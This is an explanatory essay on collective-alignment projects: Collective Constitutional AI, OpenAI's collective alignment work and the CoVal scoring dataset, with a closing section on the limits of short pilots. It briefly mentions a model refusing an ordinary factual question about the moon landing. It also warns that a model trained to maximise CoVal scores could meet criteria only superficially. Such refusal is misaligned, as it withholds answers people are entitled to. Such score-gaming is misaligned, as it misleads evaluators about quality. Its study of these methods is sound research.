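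People may also favour a text because of who or what wrote it, or because using the system has won them over. Blind comparison by people who never used the system avoids both problems, but the alternatives need to be good ones. *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), asked people to rank three chatbot answers to the same question: an existing answer, a rewrite guided by criteria that members of the public had supplied, and a rewrite guided only by general helpfulness and clarity. Both rewritten answers had gone through the same number of rewrites, so comparing them could show whether people liked the public's criteria or just liked polished text.

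The options also have to differ, or people cannot express a disagreement. A mediator that offers four versions of the same compromise could get high ratings from people who would have preferred something else. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* argues for generating deliberately different candidate answers, and reports that simple changes to the prompt made training methods much better at learning differing preferences. Its dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries.

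The easiest way to detect vagueness is to test what people think they have agreed to. The gardeners' organiser could ask each member whether the adopted text allows slug pellets in May. If all nine accepted the bland text, but six think it forbids the pellets and three think it allows them, they have agreed only on the wording. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is well written.

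### How votes became rules in Collective Constitutional AI

Most pilots ask the public about a policy. A few have asked how an AI system itself should behave, then changed the system. The best-documented early example dates from 2023, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how votes became rules:

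1. The team recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and location.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a modified version of Polis. They generally had to vote 30 times before adding a statement of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.
3. Polis found two opinion groups. The team ranked the statements by their cross-group score and kept those above about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85% agreement in each group.
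4. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained a model on the resulting list, or "constitution". In this method, a language model uses the written principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices teach the model being trained which answers to prefer.

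The votes ranked the statements, but the researchers decided how many to include. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. Once included, a principle that nearly everyone backed had no more formal weight than one that only just qualified.

Moderators had already removed some requests as irrelevant, including one that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no way to do so. AI agents that can send messages now could, so organisers today would have to let people vote on that request.

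*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that this process is a kind of majority rule. A statement that either opinion group rejected would have scored close to zero, however popular it was overall. But a minority too small to form its own group, or spread across both, had no such protection.

### What changed in the model

The researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same, so any differences between the models should come from the rules. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

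The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. It also handled some controversial questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are confident that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

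On a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model matched Americans' political views slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it may have been doing what participants asked, since they wanted it to be impartial. Sharing a group's opinions is different from behaving as the group wants, so a test of one can be misleading about the other.

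The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody measured how often the model followed its rules. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input as behaviour that is consistent with the public's preferences, and acknowledge that they had no direct measure of it. When they presented the model with some of its own principles, it tended to agree with those it was shown, but agreeing with a rule is much easier than following it. They also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the answers can show that differences exist but not how common they are.

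More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. *SpecEval* (2025) then tested 16 models from six companies on the developers' own rules. The best result was an average of 84%, for a Claude model on Anthropic's constitution. Newer models may do better, but a public constitution would need the same kind of audit before anyone could say that the model follows the public's rules.

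The audit would also have to cover conflicts between rules. Participants voted on each statement separately, so they never said whether being friendly matters more than being objective when a user insists that the moon landing was faked. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. The public's input could matter most here, because it is easy to support a rule without having to weigh it against anything. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart.

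### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI already had a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. In 2025, the company looked for places where people disagreed with those rules, rather than asking the public to write its own.

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. The language model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

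The 80% is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI says earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The ranker might have agreed with people because it had learned what they like, even where the Spec was vague.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a language model studied the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported the proposals. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as a case in which a user hinted at suicide, but a researcher couldn't read every response if a million people took part.

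OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, so the public's role was advisory. The company says it is less likely to accept changes to its most important rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives examples of changes that OpenAI did and did not adopt. OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. It rejected a popular proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass targeting. It also postponed allowing erotica for adults, which a large share of participants had supported.

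The erotica proposal shows how hard it is to trace a survey's influence. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying the company was not the world's "elected moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By March 2026 it had dropped the plan. Experts quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) pointed to investors' dislike of legal and political uncertainty and to growing public concern about children's safety. OpenAI acknowledges that survey participants did not have to consider children's safety when they judged the question. The company may have had good reasons to change its mind, but neither decision is evidence that the survey controlled what the model does.

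The project's published results are also about rules, not model behaviour. Huang and colleagues could compare two trained models. OpenAI, by contrast, compared people's rankings with a document and then edited the document, so its results don't show how much its models changed.

### CoVal and the choice of a score

*CoVal*, published in January 2026, used the same participants to study why people prefer one answer to another. For each prompt, participants rated criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps contradictory views, while a shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible.

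In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score. With the same average rating, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated. Participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so each of those has a single rating. The fourth root keeps popular criteria from overwhelming such individual contributions, but a square root would also have been a reasonable choice, and it would have made the popular criteria count four times as much.

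Disagreement among participants can get lost in the shorter version, which Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge often reflects the dominant views. For example, one prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the final criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Doing both would be difficult, and a parent who believes otherwise would notice that the score favours the affirming view.

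In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order. They are therefore more useful for estimating what this crowd prefers than what one member prefers.

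Hitzig and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to combine preferences. They also warn against training a model to maximise the score, because it could learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. CoVal currently measures models and does not give the public control over them.

Both companies have continued to revise their rules. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, and Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. A list of contributors can't show how much the public influenced a document. For that, a company would have to publish which rules came from the public and which public proposals it rejected.

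### What short and friendly pilots can't reveal

Participants in these projects had little reason to misstate their views, but people with more at stake could misstate theirs to change the result. Suppose the gardeners adopt the text with the highest average rating. The three opponents of a ban could give the bland text 10 instead of an honest 6, which would raise its average to 7.3 and defeat the ban. If the other six noticed and gave the bland text 0, the ban would win again, but the ratings would no longer show that all nine members would have accepted the bland text.

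*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* predicts that some people could learn to manipulate an AI mediator through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. Participants have no time to learn this in a one-hour session. Organisers could test for it by running the same process several times with the same group and paying some members to get a particular result by any means the rules allow.

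The stakes were also low, since someone who wanted a friendlier chatbot and didn't get one has lost very little. The same paper describes a much harder case, the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably give them, and critics asked whether this was unfair to older people. After a 20-year process that included public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. When there are too few kidneys, any change that moves one patient up the list moves another down, and careful drafting can't remove that conflict. A pilot in which everyone can agree shows little about how an AI mediator would handle such a conflict.

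People's views may also change after a pilot ends. If a gardener who supported the ban turns against it after losing her whole crop to slugs, an agent that still votes for it no longer represents what she wants. An agent that guessed at such changes could make the opposite mistake and vote against a ban she still supports. Low and colleagues point out that when a user's view changes, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the deliberation, something outside it or the passage of time. A longer pilot could measure how long an agent's record of people's views stays accurate by repeating the same questions every few months.

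Finally, a system can be perfectly aligned with its participants and still harm others. For example, the gardeners' neighbours might keep bees, and none of the nine ratings would reflect that. The 2023 project consulted only US adults and left out anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. Around that time, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, although people use its models in many other languages. High endorsement from participants can't reveal this kind of failure, even if they answer honestly. To find it, evaluators would have to identify who else the decision affects and ask a random sample of them about it.
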